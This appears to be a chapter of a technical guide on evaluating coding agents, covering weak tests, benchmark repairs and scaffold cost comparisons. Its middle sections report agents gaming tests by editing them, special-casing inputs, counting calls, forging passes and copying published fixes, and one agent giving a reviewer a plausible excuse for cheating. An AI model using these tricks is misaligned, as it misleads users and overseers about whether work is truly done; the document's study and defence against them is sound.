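A feedback loop can fix only the problems its check detects. Once the check passes, the loop stops, even if the code still doesn't do what the user wants.

Suppose an agent is adding `export --month 2026-03` to the expense program from the planning example, and it can run a test of the new option. The code can pass in at least three ways that don't show that the agent solved the problem:

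- The test is too weak. Every expense in the test data is from 2026 and the code compares only the month, so the test passes although the command would also export March 2025.
- The agent games the test. The code looks for the argument `2026-03` and returns exactly the output that the test expects.
- The agent gets the answer from outside. It finds a later version of the program online and copies the finished option. The code may be fine, but the pass is no evidence that the agent could have written it.

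### Tests that accept wrong code

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a visible test suite can miss. Agents were given 30 programs to build, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run tests that covered one feature at a time, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The hidden tests add no requirements to the written specification.

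The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap was at most 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 for some over 25,000 lines, which passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between passing tests and being correct reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. The term fits one agent's "compiler", which was a 2,900-line table of the test inputs. But they also describe features that worked separately and failed to share data, which an agent that wasn't gaming the tests could also produce if no test combined them.

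Tests from real projects have the same weakness. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent has to add a cache, which stores results for reuse, but the tests cover only error cases, so a version that never stores or finds anything passes. Engineers who reviewed the benchmark for OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of its tasks.

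Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. One task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another task, the tests cover three separate bugs, but the description covers only one.

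Those flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and the auditors chose them because models kept failing them. Problems were rarer in a smaller check of ordinary failures. In the METR study described below, project maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one.

### Code written to satisfy the test

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured gaming directly by changing the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task descriptions. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. No solution that followed the description could pass, so every pass counted as cheating.

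On SWE-bench tasks where one expected value in the tests had been changed, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. When two tests contradicted each other instead, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. On short contest problems with one changed value, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, such as recognising the test's input or counting calls to a function so that the second call returned a different answer. In one Django task, a test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string, so both comparisons succeeded.

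Letting models submit several times, with feedback after each failure, raised the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38% and the average pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%.

These rates come from tasks that models cannot solve honestly, so they overstate how often models game ordinary tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, reports that newer models still game impossible coding problems, with rates of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on a different problem set.

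### Answers from outside

The original fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public, so an agent with web access can look them up. Liu and Han found agents doing this in their early runs and discarded the results. In 312 of 439 trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models (71%), the agent fetched the original fix from GitHub, and in nearly all of these it then edited a file. The pass rate was 96% in trials where the agent fetched the fix, compared with 71% in trials where it never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 trials. Liu and Han then replaced the prompt's rule against web access with a network block.

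The answer can also be inside the container. Some versions of SWE-Bench Pro included the project's later git history, which contained the fix. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* searched passing runs for evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which the agent did this in at least one attempt.

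| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The models ran under different settings, so the table doesn't isolate a change in behavior. Some of a model's passes become failures when it stops copying. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had used a shortcut on 12 of those.

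In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine current agents on tasks with the reference fix left in the git history. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never looked for it. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on 5% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 10%, Grok 4.7 on 15%, Muse Spark 1.3 on 50% and Kimi K3 on 53%. A low rate on this test doesn't guarantee a low rate on other work, since GPT-6 Sol's cheating rate averaged 72% over ten kinds of task, including mathematics and protein design.

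Users would often want an agent to look up a published fix. Phan and colleagues count this as cheating only when the assignment makes clear that the agent should do the work itself. On a benchmark, though, looking up the fix always makes the score misleading, because most bugs that people bring to an agent have no published fix.

A model can still use answers it learned in training when its network access is blocked. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact task text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026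 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

### How SWE-Bench Pro V2 fixed its tasks and its grading

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. The table groups them by main defect.

| Defect | Effect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
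| Faulty grading setup or container | The grade may not depend on the code | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the task doesn't state | Correct code fails | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Incomplete code passes | 1 | 33 |
| Task text gives away the solution or the tests | The task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Task text contradicts the tests | Correct code fails | 10 | 5 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

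These 480 tasks are 66% of the set, about twice OpenAI's estimate. The two figures measure different things because many of the repairs changed only the grading files, for example to stop a script from running a project's entire test suite.

Dan and colleagues first used models to find suspect tasks in two audits. The first audit compared each task's text with its tests and original fix. In the second, strong agents attempted every task, and a model classified each failure as caused by the agent or the task. The second audit flagged 39 tasks that the first missed, because some faults appear only when a good solution fails. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the 200 flagged tasks.

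The engineers had to state in the text every behavior that the hidden tests check, without describing how the original fix works. They never changed a test to match the text, and they dropped a task if the fault was in its tests. To check each rewritten text, a second engineer who had seen neither the old version nor the fix wrote a solution from it. The team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

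They also closed three routes to an unearned pass:

1. While the agent works, its container can reach only the model. Earlier, a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and with GitHub blocked only 237 of those passes held up.
2. The git history no longer contains the fix.
3. The scaffold saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the project and runs the hidden tests there.

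The fresh copy matters because the old version ran the tests in the container where the agent had worked. In a demonstration, a script got full marks without changing the source code by replacing the `python3` program with one that prints PASSED. Similarly, when Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling could not download a library, they sometimes forged an entry for it outside the project. Their code then passed in their own containers but failed in the clean ones.

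The 642 remaining tasks are now nearly solved. These are five of the eleven systems tested:

| Model | Scaffold | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

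OpenAI reports that the best score on the old version rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Newer models account for part of the further rise, so the difference between scores on the two versions doesn't measure the effect of the repairs. Some of that effect is visible in individual tasks. The old grader failed 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because the agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests also changed, and the new grader fails none for this reason. In another task, the hidden test expected the name `Sample`, but the task's text led agents to answer `Sample.app`. No system solved it until the text said to remove the ending. After that, all five systems the researchers compared solved it.

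The hard tasks separate the systems better, but Dan and colleagues chose them because several families of models had failed them, so low scores on them partly reflect that selection. Two weak points remain: a model may have memorized the public fixes, or its patch may forge a passing result. The researchers look for these separately.

### Working patches that maintainers reject

Hidden tests check what code does, while maintainers also care how it does it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

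Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject about half of the patches that passed the tests, and the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

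The maintainers rejected some code over style or a project's conventions. They rejected other code because it broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, such as the video-library patch described earlier, which changed only the test program. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, so METR doesn't conclude that they are unable to write acceptable code. The maintainers also could not run the projects' automatic checks, and all the models are now old.

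Many conventions are written rules that a program can check. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the contributor guides of 12 Python projects into 823 automatic checks, a benchmark called SWE-CC. SymPy, for example, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. Four models in two scaffolds worked on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and prepared each fix as a complete pull request.

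The agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Runs that solved their task broke an average of 7.7 out of 22.6 rules. About half of these violations were in how the agent worked, such as failing to run the test suite before committing, so reading the patch would not reveal them. The agents followed language style rules 84% of the time, but rules on disclosing the use of AI only 15% to 21%.

The prompt said where to find the rules, but only 28.9% of runs tried to open them and 12.6% got any of the text. When Dang and colleagues put the rules in a local file, compliance rose by 8.75 points, but the share of solved tasks hardly changed. This fits the earlier finding that `AGENTS.md` files change what agents do more than whether they succeed. A scaffold can do better by running the checks itself, since each check takes well under a second and needs no model call. However, not every broken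 rule would block a merge, and 64% of the checks only approximate the rule they test.

### Repeated revision and maintainability

Each round of revision can add a special case to the code instead of improving its design. Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring the gap between results on visible and hidden tests after every round. The gap never disappeared, and the largest gaps often grew. They suggest that later rounds add fixes for single features without improving the code those features share.

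This evidence is indirect, because a failed hidden test doesn't show how hard the code is to change. The chains of 20 requests described earlier are more reassuring, since agents did nearly as well on their own working code as on the developers'. Neither experiment measured how long a person needs to understand or change the code, so the effect of repeated revision on maintenance is still unclear.

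### What the safeguards achieve

Hiding the tests is the strongest protection against cheating. In ImpossibleBench, it cut successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered the score on the normal tasks because agents lost feedback. Making the test files read-only restored that score. This reduced cheating most for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests. It did not stop models from recognising the test's input.

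It is sensible to show the agent some tests and hide others, as SpecBench does. The hidden tests should combine features, because code can pass every visible test and still fail when the features are used together. If the scaffold reports a hidden test's failure to the agent, that test becomes part of the feedback, and the final check needs new hidden tests.

Clear instructions can reduce cheating, but the effect varies by model and task. On contradictory contest problems, Zhong and colleagues compared a loose prompt with one that told the model to stop if a test was wrong. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, while o3's fell from above 85% only to 33%. On SWE-bench tasks, the stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the run by reporting a faulty task worked better there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude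 Opus 4.1's changed much less. Phan and colleagues also found that reminders to work honestly reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of them.

A separate reviewing model can read the whole run and look for cheating. In ImpossibleBench, such reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Agents sometimes gave plausible excuses. In one Django task, the fix was supposed to replace outdated setting names, but the altered test expected the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the old name priority and explained this as backward compatibility, and the reviewing model accepted the explanation.

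More elaborate reviewing does better. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, one model judges a passing run, another argues against that judgment, and if they disagree, a third decides. The verdicts matched those of two human raters in all 31 sampled cases where the raters agreed with each other. The sample is small, and the system had the record of commands the agent ran, which often shows a lookup directly. It is harder to tell from the code alone whether a requirement is missing, and reviewing models did little better than chance at this in the chains of 20 requests.

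Blocking the exact route an agent used to exploit a loophole may not be enough. The same researchers repaired one task so that the recorded trick no longer worked, but the protected information was still available by another path. They now also run a fresh agent on each repaired task and review any new pass.

Human review catches problems that tests miss, as METR's maintainers showed, but it is slow. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing most code, because agents produce it faster than people can read it and reviewers end up approving whatever looks right and passes the tests. He would have agents do the reviewing and keep people for high-risk changes. He presents no new data, and he accepts that a model reviewing code may overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing it.

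Part of his argument fits the evidence, since maintainers seldom repeated the measurements behind agents' speed fixes. But models used as reviewers miss a third or more of the cheating in whole projects, so they can't replace people. METR's maintainers found faults in code that had passed its tests, although they were paid for careful work and may have read more closely than a busy team would. A reviewer with little time can start with changes to test files and conditions that contain values from the tests, because both are quick to find in a patch and are common signs of gaming.

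## Measuring what a scaffold adds and what it costs

With sound grading, a designer can find out whether a scaffold is worth its cost. This is rarely clear from leaderboards, because most entries differ in both model and scaffold. On one public terminal benchmark that Liu and Han cite, the same model scored 57.8% in one scaffold and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens. The gap could come from the scaffold's design, a faulty setup or chance.

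### A controlled comparison

A fair test changes only the scaffold:

1. Fix the model, its reasoning setting, the tasks, the limits on steps and time, and the network access.
2. Run every scaffold on every task.
3. Compare the results task by task as well as in total.
4. Run each scaffold again with nothing changed, to see how much the results vary by chance.

Most studies leave out step 4, but Liu and Han designed theirs around it. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each of which would take a person at least an hour. Four of the models also attempted the easier tasks, 445 of which could be graded. Liu and Han then compared how much the results changed when they switched scaffolds with how much they changed when they reran the same setup.

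Each scaffold also has to work in the test environment. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time it needs it, which fails without a network connection, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without this step, OpenCode's solve rate with Qwen3.6-35B on the hard tasks was 11 percentage points lower, although a gap of that size on 45 tasks could be chance. They counted attempts that ran out of steps or time as ordinary results and excluded those that failed because of a fault in the test setup.

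### A paired test with small numbers

Suppose that, with the same model, scaffold A solves 24 of 45 tasks and scaffold B solves 20. Comparing them task by task might give this:

| | B solved it | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| **A solved it** | 19 | 5 |
| **A failed** | 1 | 20 |

The 39 tasks with the same result in both scaffolds don't help to tell them apart. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of the other six tasks would be as likely to favor A as B, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1:

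(1 + 6 + 6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 14/64, or about 22%

A nine-point lead would therefore occur by chance in more than a fifth of such comparisons, while researchers usually require a probability below 5%. With six disagreements, only a 6–0 split falls below that threshold, at 2/64 or about 3%. With five, the probability is 6% even if all of them favor the same scaffold.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Two runs of the same model on the hard tasks typically disagreed on about six of the 45, which is too few for the test to detect differences reliably. Liu and Han calculate that it would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time. At that rate of disagreement, it would detect no difference, however large, more than 62% of the time. With 445 tasks, the test detects a difference of about five points 80% of the time.

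### Why one run is not enough

A larger set of tasks doesn't remove the need for reruns. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Someone who had done only the second run would have reported that OpenCode was better.

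Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this variation in 2026 by running each of several setups ten times on all of SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han report that the gap between a setup's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. By the same study's estimate, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a one-point improvement about 36. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Many advertised gains are in this range. Zhipu AI, for instance, advertises a 2.4-point lead for its scaffold over Claude Code with the same model.

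Results on a single task can vary even more. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran three scaffolds with two models, 52 times per pairing, and scored each program on a million flights that the agents had not seen. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores within a pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. When the researchers compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that ranking the scaffolds reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

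A team that only needs a good program can manage with far fewer attempts. Taking the best of three, after rejecting any that broke the rules of the task, reliably gave a better program than a single attempt, but it did not show which scaffold was best.

### Studies that found large gaps

Claw-SWE-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, runs one model in five scaffolds with the same prompt, budget, workspace and grader. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), the choice of scaffold changed the score by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model (29.4 points). *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold and found that scores for the same model differed by up to 44 points and that no scaffold was best for all models.

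Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected more examples, mostly from public leaderboards:

| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 | 12% in HAL Generalist | 46% in SWE-agent |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% in HAL Generalist | 68% in SWE-agent |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | 58.6% in SWE-agent | 72–75% in xAI's own scaffold |
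| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold | 55.4% in Claude Code |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | 69.7% in the original scaffold | 77.0% after automatic revision |

The last row comes from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin et al., 2026), which presents a method for revising a coding scaffold automatically. The gain of 7.3 points equals six or seven of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and could be due to chance if each score came from a single run.

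Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per setting. Their improved scaffold shortened the record and retried failed tool calls, while their minimal scaffold did neither. The full version did both, had the model check its work, and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
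| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The variance due to the scaffold was 7.8 times the variance due to the model. They conclude that, on long tasks and with models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model.

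The result depends largely on the condition that the models are of similar strength. The experiment used three models chosen for their nearly equal leaderboard scores, so they had little room to differ. It also had a limit of 50 steps, which is short for current agents and could favor a scaffold that wastes fewer steps. The model rankings changed between scaffolds in six of nine comparisons, but many of those rankings depended on gaps of one to three tasks in a hundred.

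### Studies that found small gaps

Liu and Han compared complete products instead of stripped-down versions. These are the pass rates on the 445 easier tasks, with the result of a second run after the comma:

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
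| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

Claude Code sends the model the most text with each call and mini-SWE-agent the least, but they differed by an average of 0.2 points across these four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hardest tasks, the three scaffolds' averages over all seven models were within 1.5 points of each other.

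The researchers also found that, on the hard tasks, a median of 13% of results switched between passing and failing after a rerun, 13% after a change of scaffold and 26% after a change of model. Which tasks only one scaffold solved was mostly luck too. With the two Qwen models, a pair of scaffolds disagreed on the same task in both runs 12 times. The same scaffold solved the task both times in five of those cases, and a different one solved it each time in the other seven.

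Two larger differences were real, and both involved OpenCode. It trailed by eight to nine points with Qwen3.8-27B and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. A developer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how it performs with the other.

Vendors often tune a scaffold to their own model, which might give that pairing an advantage. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this on 80 private tasks, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, which neither vendor makes. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% intervals for the vendor scaffold's advantage over deepagents run from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so the test rules out a very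 large advantage but not one of five points.

Arjmandi's average for Opus also combines opposite results on two kinds of task. Anthropic's scaffold was nine points behind on the 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 programming-contest tasks. He split the tasks this way after seeing the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm the difference.

Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2:

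| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

They then divided the variance in the results, counting each attempt as solved or failed. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%. Almost all the rest, 65%, was variation between runs of the same task that none of these factors explained.

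Even a useful improvement explains little of the variance in single attempts, so the 0.29% is less dramatic than it sounds. Suppose one scaffold solves 55% of tasks and another 65%. Across both, 60% of attempts succeed, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each scaffold's success rate is five points from the average, which contributes 0.05² = 0.0025. That is about 1% of the total, even though a ten-point gain would matter a great deal to a user.

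Comparing the scaffold's share with the model's is more informative. The model's share was about nine times as large, even though all three models are strong. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found a similar pattern across many benchmarks, where the range between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues' ratio of 7.8 is in the other direction, but they computed it from average scores of closely matched models, so it applies more narrowly.

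### What explains the difference

Part of the 27.4-point range in Claw-SWE-Bench comes from the adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han report that one scaffold in that study, using the same model both times, scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. A very low score is therefore a reason to read a few trajectories before blaming the scaffold's design.

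Chance also widens the gap between the best and worst scores, and it does so more when a study compares more scaffolds with one run each. It can't produce a 30-point gap, but it can produce much of a five-point gap on a few hundred tasks.

How much a scaffold adds also depends on the strength of the model. The largest gaps in the leaderboard examples are for models that are now old, and GPT-4, which had a tenfold gain from a better scaffold, is from an even earlier generation. Claude Opus 5.5 solves more than 90% of ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks in any of the three scaffolds, which leaves little to improve. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, typed tools and task lists also helped the smallest model most. High scores don't fully explain the small gaps, though, because the average gaps were also small on the 45 hardest tasks, where six of the seven models solved at most 60%.

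Some large gaps come from a specific mismatch between a model and a scaffold. OpenCode lost tasks with Qwen3.8-27B at least partly because it did not continue replies that reached the output limit. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 60.9 out of 100 in Claude Code and 28.1 in Codex on 26 tasks that combine text with other media. GLM-5.3-Flash did better in Codex, scoring 71.2 there and 52.9 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68 in both. The effect of turning off a model's reasoning can also depend on the scaffold. Turning it off lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent on Liu and Han's hard tasks, while the model's scores in the other two scaffolds rose slightly.

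A scaffold can also matter more when resources are limited. The rule Lewis used to shorten old tool results helped a lot in a very small context window but did not help in a large one.

If a strong model with a large context window is already running in a well-maintained scaffold, switching to another such scaffold will probably change the pass rate by a few points at most. If a test shows a gap of ten points or more, the most likely causes are an unreadable tool call, a cut-off reply, a missing program or a full context window. These faults are visible in the trajectories, and fixing one usually takes less work than changing scaffolds.

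### What each model call costs

The cost differences are larger and easier to measure. Every model call includes the scaffold's standing instructions and tool definitions, which came to 16,581 tokens in Claude Code and 829 in mini-SWE-agent when Liu and Han measured them with GLM-5.3-Flash. Over a run of 80 steps, this opening text alone adds up to

- Claude Code: 80 × 16,581 = 1,326,480 tokens
- mini-SWE-agent: 80 × 829 = 66,320 tokens

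The difference is about 1.26 million tokens per task, not counting any code the model reads. These sizes change between releases. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) counted about 12,800 tokens in a later version of Claude Code and 11,400 in Codex, using a different model's tokenizer.

Caching, the discount for text that repeats from the start of the previous call, makes the difference in price much smaller. If the price of repeated text is a fraction c of the normal price, an opening text of P tokens costs as much over n steps as

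P × (1 + (n − 1) × c)

tokens at full price. Here are the results for the 80 steps above, in full-price tokens:

| Price of repeated input | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 1,326,000 | 66,000 | 1,260,000 |
| 28.7% of normal (GLM-5.3-Flash) | 393,000 | 20,000 | 373,000 |
| 3.3% of normal (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 57,000 |

With DeepSeek's discount, the longer opening text costs very little. The calculation assumes that caching works on every call after the first, which is nearly true in practice. *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that 96% to 99% of the input in an earlier round of Liu and Han's experiments came from the cache.

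### When the smaller scaffold uses more tokens

The record of earlier steps often costs more than the opening text. If each step adds g tokens to the record, the total input over n steps is

n × P + g × n × (n − 1) / 2

The tokens used to resend the opening text grow in proportion to the number of steps, and those used to resend the accumulated history grow with the square of that number. A scaffold with a short opening text can therefore use more tokens than one with a long opening text if the model needs more steps in it.

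This happened with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hard tasks. The model took an average of 104 steps in Claude Code, adding about 1,308 tokens per step, and 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, adding about 1,037. With the opening text and the task description included in P, the formula gives roughly 8.8 million input tokens for Claude Code and 10.4 million for mini-SWE-agent. These are estimates, since the calculation combines averages and medians and ignores compaction, but they agree with the measured order. A task cost 0.98 yuan in Claude Code and 1.02 in mini-SWE-agent.

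GLM-5.3-Flash took about the same number of steps in both scaffolds, 88 and 80, but Claude Code cost nearly twice as much. Its average call contained 75,286 input tokens, compared with 45,897 in mini-SWE-agent. The opening text accounts for a little over half of that difference. Much of the rest seems to be the model's earlier reasoning, which Claude Code apparently resends with each call.

The next table shows the average cost per task in Liu and Han's experiments. Costs are in yuan, except those for Claude Opus 5.5, which are in dollars.

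| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 hard tasks | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview, 45 hard tasks | 2.86 | 4.13 | 2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 hard tasks | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hard tasks | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 445 other tasks | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 1.03 |
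| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hard tasks | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.08 |

The cheapest scaffold depends on the model. OpenCode was the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, mainly because the model stopped after 55 steps, but the most expensive with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the same tasks.

### Cost per solved task

A cheap run that fails is no bargain, so the fairer measure is the cost per solved task:

cost per solved task = average cost per attempt / pass rate

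Over two runs of the 45 hard tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 at an average cost of 1.95 yuan per attempt, or 4.28 yuan per solved task. OpenCode solved 36 of 90 at about 0.54 yuan per attempt, or 1.36 yuan per solved task. The five extra solutions could be due to chance, but the threefold difference in cost appeared in both runs.

Failed attempts account for much of the cost. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold. Budgets based only on successful runs will therefore be too low.

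In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the choice of scaffold affected token use much more than pass rate. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands SDK on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, pass rates differed by zero to eight points between scaffolds, and all but the largest gap could be due to chance. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it ran. OpenCode runs often sat in an idle loop until time ran out, which wasted the user's time as well as tokens, and OpenHands runs tended to fail during checking or reach the limit on turns.

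*HarnessTax* (2026), from UC Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and Arena, tested a more typical set of products. It ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi, a small open-source scaffold with four tools. Each of the 21 combinations made three attempts at each of 60 tasks, 30 from SWE-bench Lite and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The choice of scaffold changed success rates by only a few percentage points, but it changed the cost of similar results by up to a factor of five. In one example, given by Fuentes Leone (2026) in *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness*, Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% of attempts in all three scaffolds but cost twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi, partly because the first call in Claude Code contained ten times as much text.

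*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found an even larger difference between the same two scaffolds. Claude Code used two to seven times as many turns as Pi, and its cost per success was 5 to 30 times as high at similar success rates. About half of Claude Code's tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% of Pi's. Some of that checking may be worth paying for when the tests are less complete than a benchmark's, but these experiments can't show whether it is.

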